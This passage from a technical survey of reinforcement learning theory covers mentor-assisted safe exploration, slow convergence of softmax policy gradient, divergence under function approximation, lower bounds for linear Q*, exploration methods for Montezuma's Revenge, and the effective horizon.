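- In the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same history.

The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee may end up doing better. But the guarantee again compares them only from the current history onward, so it still holds if Mentee falls into a pit, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, and they warn that Mentee could still generalize badly and destroy itself while taking the action it estimates to be best.

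One experiment placed Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. A dispenser, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. The other three learners explored until they fell into traps.

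The experiment shows how much a mentor's knowledge helps, but the comparison is unfair to the other learners, which had no access to that knowledge. It doesn't compare Mentee's rule for deferring with a simpler one, such as asking at random 7% of the time. Mentee also knew in advance that the mentor chose uniformly at random from some set of directions in each cell.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent with a mentor must, in general, either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the usual sense of online learning, both the rate of asking and the regret can go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to ordinary rewards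 in MDPs with irreversible moves. Under standard assumptions from online learning, both the agent's regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of time steps.

These agents can ask their mentors for help less and less often because they transfer what they learn between similar states. For example, suppose a robot reads a temperature between 0 and 1 at every step, and the mentor goes on below a fixed threshold and turns back above it. The robot knows that the threshold exists but not where it is. It needs to ask only when the reading falls between the highest reading at which it has seen the mentor go on and the lowest at which it has seen the mentor turn back. If the readings are independent and uniformly random, and the threshold is in the middle, the robot asks about 27 questions in a million steps and never makes a mistake.

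An adversary who chose the readings could always pick one inside the remaining gap, forcing the robot to ask every time. The guarantees therefore require either some limit on how adversarial the inputs can be or a simpler class of policies. They also require a mentor who is available whenever the robot asks and who knows the safe answer.

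## Policy gradient: slow convergence with exact gradients

Most of the learners so far are slow because they lack data or make poor use of it. Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly by small steps, can be slow for another reason. Even a program that knows the whole MDP and computes every step exactly may need more steps than any computer could carry out. (Engineers also train language models with such methods, which a later section covers.)

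### The softmax policy

A softmax policy stores a number θ(s, a) for each action in each state and takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ exp θ(s, b),

where the sum runs over all actions b in s. Gradient ascent repeatedly changes each θ in proportion to its effect on V, the expected discounted reward from a random starting state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write this effect as

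∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a) / (1−γ).

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in s. A(s, a) is the advantage, the Q-value of a minus the average Q-value of the actions the policy takes in s. The formula includes the factor π(a | s), so an action that the policy almost never takes has almost no gradient, however good it is.

### Two actions

Take one state and two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the better action. Then V = p, the advantages are 1−p and −p, and the two gradients are p(1−p) and −p(1−p). Let z be the θ of the better action minus the θ of the other, so that z = ln(p/(1−p)). If the steps are infinitely small, z changes at the rate

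dz/dt = 2p(1−p) = 2 / (2 + e^z + e^(−z)).

If p starts at 10^−6, z starts at −13.8, and p reaches 1/2 when z = 0. The time this takes is the integral of (2 + e^z + e^(−z))/2 from −13.8 to 0, which is

13.8 + (e^13.8 − e^(−13.8))/2, or about 500,000.

With a step size of 0.4, that is about 1.25 million updates. Most of them barely increase p, which has risen only to 10^−5 after 450,000 units of time.

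Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each θ affects the action probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues show that for a softmax table this cancels both d(s) and π(a | s), so each θ(s, a) changes in proportion to A(s, a)/(1−γ). In the example, dz/dt = (1−p) − (−p) = 1, so z goes from −13.8 to 0 in 13.8 units of time. The time grows with ln(1/p) instead of 1/p.

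Plain gradient ascent also slows down near the best policy, because p(1−p) is just as small when p is near 1. Raising p from 1/2 to 1 − 10^−6 takes another 500,000 units. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove that in any MDP, the loss eventually shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

### Where the episodes start

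The factor d(s) can slow convergence as much as π(a | s) does. In the combination lock with 50 positions and two actions, the chance of opening the lock is p^50, where p is now the probability of the right action at each position. The exact gradient for each right action is p^50(1−p), which is about 4 × 10^−16 when the policy starts by choosing at random. By the same kind of integral as before, gradient ascent from this start needs about 5 × 10^13 units of time to open the lock reliably, even though the exact gradient identifies the right action at every position.

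Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result for a chain with four actions per state, using the action probabilities as the parameters. If the right action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient on a chain of about 600 states is smaller than 10^−71, while the policy's value is at least 75 below the best possible.

The lock becomes much easier if attempts start at a random position. One attempt in 50 then starts at the last position, where a single right action opens the lock. The probability of choosing that action reaches 99% within 2,700 units of time, and the learner then masters the other positions in reverse order. Theorems about policy gradient therefore usually assume that every state is sometimes a starting state. This can be easy to arrange in a simulator, but the assumption removes most of the exploration problem.

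### Convergence in the limit, then a rate

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the values of all states converge to the optimum with such starts, exact gradients and a step size of at most (1−γ)³/8. Steps this small never lower the value of any state, so the values must converge. Proving that their limit is the optimum is harder, because the gradient nearly vanishes at every almost deterministic policy, good or bad. The theorem gives no rate, and they conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow.

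Mei and colleagues then proved that in a bandit, after t updates with step size 0.4, the expected reward is within 5/(c²t) of the best, where c is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. They also showed that c does not approach zero as t grows, so coming within ε of the best takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε.

The difficulty is that c depends on the path the policy takes. If all K actions start out equally likely, c is at least 1/K and the bound is 5K²/t. In the two-action example, c is 10^−6, and the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1/2 only after 10^13 updates, although 1.25 million are enough.

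The best action can also become rarer during training. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, it needed more than 7,000 updates to move off the second action. The average reward at the swapped start is 0.149, so the gradients are 0.01 × 0.851 for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751 for the second. The second action's θ rises more than four times as fast because the policy takes that action more often. Once the second action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, and the best action's gradient is its low probability times an advantage of only about 0.1.

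In an MDP, c is the lowest probability of the best action in any state at any time, and the bound also contains the sixth power of the discount horizon. For the three-room robot at γ = 0.9, starting in a random room, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 only after about four billion updates, even if the best action's probability never falls below its starting value of 1/2 in any room.

### A chain in which delays compound

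Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how small c can get. They construct MDPs in which gradient ascent with step size η needs at least

(k₁/η) · S^(2^(k₂/(1−γ)))

updates before its average loss over all S states falls to 0.07, where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. The exponent of S is itself exponential in the discount horizon. The result holds under conditions that look favourable:

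- Every state is equally likely as a start, and every action is equally likely at first.
- No state has more than three actions.
- The gradients are exact.
- The step size is constant and below (1−γ)²/5.

The discount factor must also exceed 0.96, and S must be at least some constant times 1/(1−γ)⁶.

The core of the MDP is a chain of states numbered 1 to H, with H proportional to the discount horizon. The best policy moves down the chain, passing through an intermediate state at each link, and collects a reward close to 1 at the end. From state 3 upwards, the learner can stop for a reward of about 0.5, continue towards the state one below for no immediate reward, or gamble. Gambling gives a slightly smaller reward than stopping but has a small chance of leading towards the state two below.

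Suppose that state s−2 takes T updates to learn enough for its value to pass about 0.5. Leaving out constants and factors of η and 1−γ, state s then develops as follows:

1. Until T, continuing looks worst because the states below haven't learned what to do. Its probability in state s falls to about 1/T, as the probability of the worse action does in the two-action case.
2. After T, gambling beats stopping, so gambling takes over. Continuing becomes the best choice too, but it is so rare that its θ hardly moves. Eventually stopping is about as rare as continuing, and both have a θ of about −½ ln T. The three θ's in a state always add up to zero, so gambling has a θ of about ln T. The probability of continuing is then about e^(−½ ln T − ln T) = T^(−1.5).
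3. A rare action needs a time proportional to the inverse of its probability to recover, as in the two-action calculation. State s therefore takes about T^1.5 updates.

The delays compound along the chain. If state 1 took 1,000 updates and the omitted factors were all 1, state 3 would take about 32,000, state 5 about 5.6 million, state 7 about 13 billion, and state 21 about 10^173. The actual construction has many copies of the first two states. Each copy gets only a small share of the starting probability, so even these states need on the order of S/η updates.

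This is consistent with Mei and colleagues' rate. The loss still eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, but the constant factor is enormous.

The theorem is much less informative about problems of realistic size. Li and colleagues don't state their constants in the theorem, but the conditions in their proof require more than 10^38 states, and no computer could store a table that large. The proof does establish that uniform starts and exact gradients do not guarantee a polynomial number of updates. Mei and colleagues' three-action problem, which can be written on one line, shows a mild form of the same slow convergence.

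### What natural gradients and entropy repair

With exact gradients, natural policy gradient avoids the problem. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates if the step size is at least (1−γ)² ln A, where A is the number of actions. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states. At γ = 0.99, getting within 0.07 of the best value takes at most about 290,000 updates, including in Li and colleagues' MDPs. The bound assumes that all actions start with equal probability. Starting with a lower probability on the best action would add a term that grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of that probability, as in the two-action case.

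A more common remedy is entropy regularization, which adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so this bonus discourages nearly deterministic policies. Mei and colleagues prove that the remaining loss, measured with the bonus included, then shrinks exponentially in the number of updates t, instead of as 1/t. However, the policy converges to a slightly suboptimal one, which in a bandit gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the action's reward.

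Escape from a bad start can still be slow despite exponential convergence, because the rate again depends on the lowest probability along the way. In the two-action example, the bonus changes the speed of z to 2p(1−p)(1−τz). With τ = 0.1 and z = −13.8, z moves only 2.4 times as fast as without the bonus, because its speed still contains the factor p.

Agarwal and colleagues use a stronger penalty, the log barrier, which adds to the objective λ times the average of ln π(a | s) over all states and actions. Entropy lies between 0 and ln A, but the log barrier's penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. With two actions, the log barrier adds λ(1−2p), which is close to λ even when p is tiny, to the speed of z. For a suitable λ, they prove a bound that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the discount horizon and 1/ε, provided the starting states cover those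 that the best policy visits. The table compares the methods on the two-action example, with exact gradients.

| Method | Time for p to rise from 10^−6 to 1/2 | Final p |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 500,000 | 1 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 220,000 | 0.99995 |
| Log barrier, λ = 0.1 | 110 | 0.95 |
| Natural gradient | 14 | 1 |

Entropy regularization is better at keeping a policy out of such corners than at helping it leave them. Suppose the better action looks worse by 0.5 for a long time, much as continuing does in Li and colleagues' chain. With τ = 0.1, the action's probability settles at about e^(−5), or 0.7%, whereas without regularization it would keep falling until the misleading period ended. A smaller τ distorts the final policy less but also protects less. With τ = 0.02, the probability settles at about 10^−11. Li and colleagues leave open how much entropy regularization would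 help in MDPs like theirs.

### Learning from samples

A learner that doesn't know the MDP has to estimate the gradient, for example with REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992. In a bandit with step size η, after action a yields reward R, REINFORCE adds η(1−π(a))R to θ(a) and subtracts ηπ(b)R from θ(b) for every other action b. The average update equals the exact gradient step.

A single step can still make the worse action more likely. If the two rewards are 1 and 0.5, taking the worse action raises its probability, because its reward is positive. The learner then takes it more often, which can raise its probability further.

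For natural policy gradient, this feedback can be permanent. After the learner takes action a and receives reward R, the sampled version adds ηR/π(a) to θ(a) and leaves the other θ's unchanged. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0.5, the starting probabilities are equal and η = 1. The learner takes the worse action first with probability 0.5, and if it keeps taking that action, the probability rises to 0.73, 0.84, 0.91 and so on. The chance of trying the better action shrinks geometrically, so these chances have a finite sum and the probability of never trying it is above zero. Multiplying the probabilities of the worse action gives a 24% chance that the learner takes it forever.

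REINFORCE doesn't get stuck in this way because the factor that makes it slow, 1−π(a), shrinks its updates as π(a) approaches 1. Even if the learner keeps taking the worse action, the chance of trying the other one falls only as 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so it eventually tries the other action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines a method's committal rate on an action as the speed at which it would settle on that action if it sampled nothing else. The paper proves that a method can find the best action with probability 1 only if it has a low committal rate on every inferior action.

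*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) showed that REINFORCE finds the best action with probability 1 if its constant step size is small enough for the particular bandit. A constant step size can work because the noise fades as the policy settles on one action. The average squared size of the sampled gradient is at most proportional to 1−π(k), where π(k) is the probability of the most likely action, k.

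*Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to every constant step size, provided no two actions have the same mean reward. The main step is to show that the learner can't take just one action forever. Suppose it took every action except i only finitely often. By the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, also used in the proof for GLIE exploration, the other actions' probabilities would have a finite sum over time. The total change in every θ would then be finite, including θ(i), whose updates contain the factor 1−π(i). But if every θ stays bounded, every action's probability stays above some fixed positive number, so the learner takes every action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

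*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies bandits in which the policy computes each action's θ from that action's features. It proves that policy gradient converges at any constant step size if the features meet certain conditions.

The delays can still be very long. With rewards of 1 and 0.5 and η = 10, REINFORCE has about a 16% chance of taking the worse action in all of its first million steps. The first of these steps raises the worse action's probability from 0.5 to 0.993.

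Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies how small the step size must be for low regret. He replaces the sampled updates with a continuous random process, which he believes, but does not prove, is a close approximation. Let Δ be the gap in mean reward between the best action and the next best. With two actions, a step size slightly below Δ gives regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps n. With more actions, his guarantee requires a step size of at most about Δ²/ln n. For Δ = 0.1 and a million steps, his formula gives a maximum of 0.00004. The learner must also be given the gap in advance.

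Some bandits do require a much smaller step size. Lattimore constructs one with two nearly equal good actions and many bad ones. As the bad actions lose probability, both good ones gain it, but whichever gets ahead by chance gains faster. Unless the step size is at most of order Δ², one good action has nearly all the probability by the time the bad ones have almost none, and it may be the slightly worse one. The expected regret is then of order nΔ, as if the learner had always taken the second-best action. This is compatible with convergence in the limit, because the number of actions must grow with ln n, so for any fixed bandit the result covers only a limited number of steps.

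None of these remedies leads the learner to a reward it has never seen. In the combination lock, the sampled gradient is exactly zero until the first success, so a policy that starts random stays random until then. Natural policy gradient would solve the lock quickly with exact advantages, but a learner that has never reached the last position can't estimate the advantage there. The entropy bonus only keeps the learner choosing at random. Mei and colleagues also note that entropy regularization encourages exploration regardless of what the learner is still uncertain about.

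## Atari games: too many states to visit

The guarantees so far assume that a learner can visit every state that matters, usually many times, but it can't do this in a video game. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) listed every reachable state in 155 short tasks, most from video games. No task lasted more than 200 steps, yet the largest had tens of millions of states. A full game can last thousands of steps, so a learner never sees most of its states.

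Deep learners therefore replace the table with a neural network, which computes Q-values from the screen using weights that all states share. The best-known example is DQN (deep Q-network), which Mnih and colleagues trained on Atari 2600 games using Q-learning and ε-greedy exploration. Shared weights let the learner estimate the value of a screen it has never seen, but Watkins and Dayan's theorem no longer applies, because it requires a separate entry for every state and action.

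### When shared weights make the estimates diverge

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that has two states and a single weight, w. The estimated value is w in the first state and 2w in the second. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. The first state leads to the second, so an update in the first state with step size α adds α(2γw − w) to w. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this multiplies w by 1.08, and 100 such updates make w about 2,200 times larger. Each update moves the estimate towards its target, 1.8w, but also raises the target.

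Suppose the second state leads back to itself, with a 1% chance at each step that the episode ends instead. A learner that updates states as often as it visits them keeps w from growing, because it updates the second state about 100 times for each update of the first, and those updates shrink w. If it updates both states equally often, w still grows. Q-learning can have this problem because it learns about the greedy policy from steps that another policy chose, so it may update some states too rarely.

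An example that Baird published in 1995 satisfies almost every condition of the convergence theorem. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) describes it in full. The example has seven states and two actions, and all rewards are 0. One action leads to state 7 and the other to one of the first six states at random. The learner chooses between the actions with equal probability, so it keeps trying both in every state. Its 14 weights could represent any table of values for the 14 state–action pairs exactly, yet Q-learning still diverges. The convergence proof relied on the largest error in the table shrinking, but here correcting one entry changes others and can increase their errors.

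The "deadly triad" is Sutton and Barto's name for a dangerous combination of shared weights, targets computed from the learner's own estimates, and learning about a policy other than the one it follows. DQN has all three and still learned many games. To see how often the combination causes problems, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on each of 57 games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning targets, 61% of runs produced estimates beyond that limit. Estimates often rose above a million, but they usually came back down, and none grew without bound. Computing the targets from an older copy of the network, as DQN does, made estimates beyond the limit much less common. No theorem rules out permanent divergence, but these results suggest that it is rare in practice. The runs were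 fairly short, at about 20 million frames each.

### Why a linear Q* is not enough

Divergence is a fault of one learning rule, so a better rule might avoid it. To find out what any rule could achieve, theorists study a simpler setting than neural networks. Each state–action pair has d known numerical features, and Q* is exactly a weighted sum of them. The learner only has to find the d weights. If it could measure Q* directly, about d measurements would be enough.

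Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that finding a near-optimal policy can take exponentially many samples even when the optimal action values are a linear function of d known features. For episodes of H steps, the number of samples grows exponentially in d or in H, whichever gives the smaller number. This holds even if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state.

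Their example depends on differences between actions that become exponentially small. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, show that without a simulator the problem remains hard even if the best action is always better than the others by at least 1/24. Their MDP has m ordinary states and m actions. One action, a*, is best in every ordinary state, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. Taking a* ends the episode with a reward of at least 1/8. Most other actions give a small negative reward and lead to another ordinary state with probability at most 1/2; otherwise the episode ends.

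Until the last step, the rewards and transitions of the other actions are the same whichever action is a*. The learner can therefore find a* only by choosing it by luck or by surviving to the last step, where all rewards depend on a*. The probability of surviving to the end of a 50-step episode is less than one in 500 trillion. Choosing a* by luck is just as unlikely if m is large enough, and m can grow exponentially with d because a d-dimensional space can contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular vectors.

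However, the construction is hard only when it has many features. With d features, it has about e^(d/288) actions. For 1,000 features that is only 32, and a learner could try them all. For 10,000 features it is about 10^15, whereas an Atari game has at most 18 actions. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz and Szepesvári, 2021) later proved an exponential lower bound that needs far fewer actions, on the order of d^(1/4) or √H, whichever is smaller.

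Wang and colleagues' MDP is no longer hard when the learner has a simulator, because it can go straight to the last step, where every reward is a weighted sum of the features, and work out the weights from about d rewards. Weisz and colleagues prevent this by making the last step's rewards noisy and the differences between them tiny.

Randomness also matters. Weisz and colleagues cite a result by Wen and Van Roy that in fully deterministic MDPs, a learner can exploit a linear Q* to act suboptimally at most d times. Atari games are nearly deterministic, but a designer would still need features that make Q* exactly linear, which is hard to check before the game is solved.

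### Why a linear MDP is enough

In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities themselves are linear in the features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, write this as

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ and p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′),

where the learner knows the features φ but not θ or μ. In the simplest case the features are weights that add up to 1, and each action draws the next state from a mixture of d fixed lotteries.

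The robot's corridor with 50 flickering lamps has 3.4 × 10^15 states, but it is a linear MDP with six features, one for each combination of room and action. Six are enough because the room and the action determine the next room, and the lamps are random whatever the robot does.

In a linear MDP, the target is always linear in the features, even if the learner's estimates of the next states' values are wrong, so regression can recover it from samples. This is because the reward is linear in the features, and so is the expected estimate after an action, which is the sum of the estimate's averages under the d lotteries, weighted by the action's features. If only Q* is linear, the target is guaranteed to be linear only when it is computed from the correct values. Other targets may not fit any choice of weights. In the example with w and 2w, the targets are about 1.8w in both states, but the estimate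 for the second state has to be twice the estimate for the first.

Jin and colleagues' learner fits its weights by regression, starting from the last step of the episode, and adds a bonus to every estimate. The bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n measures how much data the learner has about pairs with similar features. In the corridor, n is essentially the number of times the robot has taken that action in that room, regardless of the lamps. The regret after T steps is at most on the order of √(d³H³T), ignoring logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of states. For the corridor with lamps and H = 10, this bound falls below the trivial limit of T after about 200,000 steps. The minimax bound for finite MDPs, which counts every lamp pattern as a separate state, needs about 7 × 10^17 steps to do the same. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision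 Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) improved the regret bound to dH√T, which is nearly the best possible and falls below T after 3,600 steps.

A weaker condition, called linear Bellman completeness, can also be enough. If each lamp usually stayed as it was, the next state would depend on the current lamps, so the six features would no longer make the MDP linear. But the condition would still hold, because every target computed from these features would depend only on the room and the action. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) proves that this condition makes efficient online learning possible when there are few actions.

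None of this carries over directly to a deep learner, which has to find its features during training. The theorems assume features that are given in advance and fit almost perfectly. If the true probabilities differ from linear ones by ζ, Jin and colleagues' bound grows by ζdHT. With 100 features (d) and 50 steps per episode (H), this term alone exceeds the trivial limit unless ζ is below 1/5,000.

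### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is the Atari game that researchers most often use to test exploration. Its first level has 24 rooms, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that the player has to visit at least 15 to pass it. The player also has to collect three of the four keys and save two of them until the third-to-last room, so opening the wrong door can make the level impossible to finish. According to *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the only rewards in the first room are 100 points for fetching the key and 300 for opening a door.

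In *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN scored 0 in 2015, the same as random play, while the usual human benchmark is 4,753 points. An ε-greedy learner almost never reaches the first key, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. Even much later agents can score 0. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) lists six scores for learning agents, of which three are 0 and the highest is 2,890.

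Bellemare and colleagues made the first large advance in 2016 with pseudo-counts, which replace the exact counts that optimistic learners use. A model of the screens seen so far gives each screen a probability, which rises when the screen appears again. With exact counting, a screen seen N times in n steps would have probability ρ = N/n before its next appearance and ρ′ = (N+1)/(n+1) afterwards. Solving for N gives

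N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If the model generalizes, the pseudo-count formula gives a new screen a count above zero when it resembles familiar ones. The learner received a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the pseudo-count, and averaged about 3,400 points. The bonus has the same form as in optimistic Q-learning, but the regret proof no longer applies because it needs bonuses large enough to keep every estimate above its true value. A familiar room may look almost the same when the player has a key, so its pseudo-count can be high, and its bonus small, just when the room is worth exploring again.

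Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives the learner a bonus based on prediction error instead of visit counts. One network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The error is large on unfamiliar screens. RND averaged about 8,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, well above the human benchmark. Like R-MAX, it favours what it hasn't seen enough of, but no theorem relates its error to the number of visits. Random changes on the screen can also mislead it. In the corridor with the lamps, almost every pattern is new, so the error could stay high even in rooms the robot has visited often. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding progress in learning to predict instead. Its learner began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

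Another weakness of bonus-based methods is that a deep learner has to train its policy towards a bonus that shrinks as it learns, whereas R-MAX computes a new plan whenever its knowledge changes. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) argue in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that this makes such methods inherently inefficient.

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2019, avoids the problem by resetting the game to earlier states. It groups similar situations into cells and saves a game state for each cell it reaches, then repeatedly loads a saved state and takes random actions from there. This version averaged more than 43,000 points, and a version with hand-written knowledge of the game averaged more than 650,000. According to *TopoExplore* (2026), a cell in the second version contains the level, the room, the keys and the player's approximate position.

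The combination lock shows why resets help so much. Suppose a lock has two actions at each position, and a learner saves every position it reaches. On each try, it loads a saved position at random and takes one random action. With k saved positions, it picks the furthest one with probability 1/k and the right action there with probability 1/2, so it advances after 2k tries on average. Opening a lock with 50 positions then takes 2,550 tries on average, compared with about 10^15 attempts if the learner always starts from the first position.

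Like E3, Go-Explore returns to the edge of what it knows and explores from there. But E3 has to find its own way back, while Go-Explore needs a simulator to reset the game. Resets also undo irreversible mistakes, such as wasting a key, and Wang and colleagues' result shows that a simulator can make an exponential difference. Go-Explore's scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a learner could explore without resets. Agent57, a 2020 system that plays without them, averaged a little over 9,000 points. Even with resets, Go-Explore isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, because a cell may combine situations with different futures.

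Mhammedi and Cohan's method, GowU, keeps the resets but doesn't need hand-designed cells. It runs a group of players (32 in some experiments) that take short bursts of random actions. When a player dies, GowU replaces it with a copy of the most successful survivor, using RND's error to break ties. If all of them die, GowU rewinds them by up to 20 bursts. Mhammedi and Cohan report that GowU finds high-scoring routes in about a tenth of the steps that bonus methods need.

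GowU turns these routes into a policy that can play from the start by first training near the end of a successful route and gradually moving the starting point back. This works for the same reason that policy gradient learns to open the lock more easily when some attempts start at the last position. Mhammedi and Cohan report the best results so far on Montezuma's Revenge among methods without game-specific knowledge.

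### Why random exploration often works

Montezuma's Revenge is unusual among Atari games. DQN learned many of the others with only random exploration, although worst-case theory predicts exponential learning times. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan built the BRIDGE collection of tasks to find out why. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of generated video games) and 33 small grid worlds, all deterministic. The complete table for each task let them compute its exact Q-values and compare theoretical bounds with the actual learning times of DQN and PPO, a widely used policy gradient method.

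In 104 of the 155 tasks, a player can act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The three-room corridor narrowly lacks this property. At γ = 0.9, if the robot chooses all later actions by coin toss, *back* in A is worth 1.74 and *on* is worth 1.68, so *back* wrongly looks better. Applying the Bellman equation once to these values changes them to 1.76 and 1.97, and *on* is then best in every room. The robot therefore needs to plan two actions ahead before it assumes random play.

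The effective horizon builds on this idea. It comes from a simple algorithm called GORP ("greedy over random policy"), which chooses the actions of an episode one at a time:

1. From the current step, try every sequence of k actions. Play each one m times, continuing with random actions until the episode ends.
2. Average the total rewards for each sequence.
3. Fix the first action of the best sequence and move on to the next step.

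With A actions and episodes of H steps, GORP takes H²·A^k·m steps in total. The effective horizon E is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. With those values of k and m, GORP needs H²·A^E steps, while any learner needs about H·A^H/2 steps in the worst case.

In a combination lock, E is about as large as H, because random play after a right first action almost never opens the lock. If the learner instead earns a point for every right action before its first mistake, E is small, even if it receives all its points at the end of the attempt. A right first action then earns at least one point and a wrong one earns none, so a few random attempts are enough to tell them apart.

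For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game with three actions, E is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with 10^25 in the worst case. PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the bound is still more than a hundred times too high.

The table shows how well different bounds predicted PPO's results on BRIDGE. The second column gives each bound's rank correlation with PPO's learning time in the tasks PPO solved, and the third gives the factor by which the bound was typically wrong. The last column gives the share of tasks where the bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed within five million steps. The covering bound is based on how long random actions take to try every action in every state, and the planning-window bound leaves out rewards more than a certain number of steps ahead.

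| Predictor | Rank correlation | Typical factor | Success predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 63% |
| Covering | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10^6 | 72% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 75% |
| States × actions × H | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's learning time | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

The effective horizon predicted PPO's results about as well as DQN's actual learning time did. The worst-case bound was hardly more accurate than always predicting success, which would have been right 61% of the time. These percentages somewhat overstate every predictor's accuracy, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each threshold to fit the tasks it was tested on. They also considered Dann and colleagues' myopic exploration gap, but found its bounds impractical and often vacuous.

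The evidence is weaker for changes to the rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues created 77 versions of the grid worlds with added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the planning window gave a higher correlation, 0.70.

Engineers also can't yet use the effective horizon to predict whether training will work, because computing it generally requires the complete table of the task. For full-length Atari games, Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare GORP's scores with those of the deep learners. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and one of them in three more.

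GORP returns to a state by replaying exactly the same actions, which fails in a random environment. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces GORP's averages with regression. Its algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the total reward under random play, then applies the Bellman equation up to k−1 times, refitting the network each time. Since k is small, errors have few chances to build up. The number of steps SQIRL needs is exponential only in a version of the effective horizon for random environments. The proof assumes that the network predicts well on new data of the same kind as its training data, which is a much weaker assumption than a linear MDP requires.

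To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues made the BRIDGE tasks random by repeating the previous action 25% of the time. Within five million steps, PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both deep learners solved and none of those that both failed. This is good evidence that deep learners succeed largely where random play already shows which actions are good. But SQIRL's total overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks, because the researchers searched for the best values of its parameters k and m separately for each task. PPO also solved many tasks that SQIRL didn't, and the effective horizon doesn't explain those successes.

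## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

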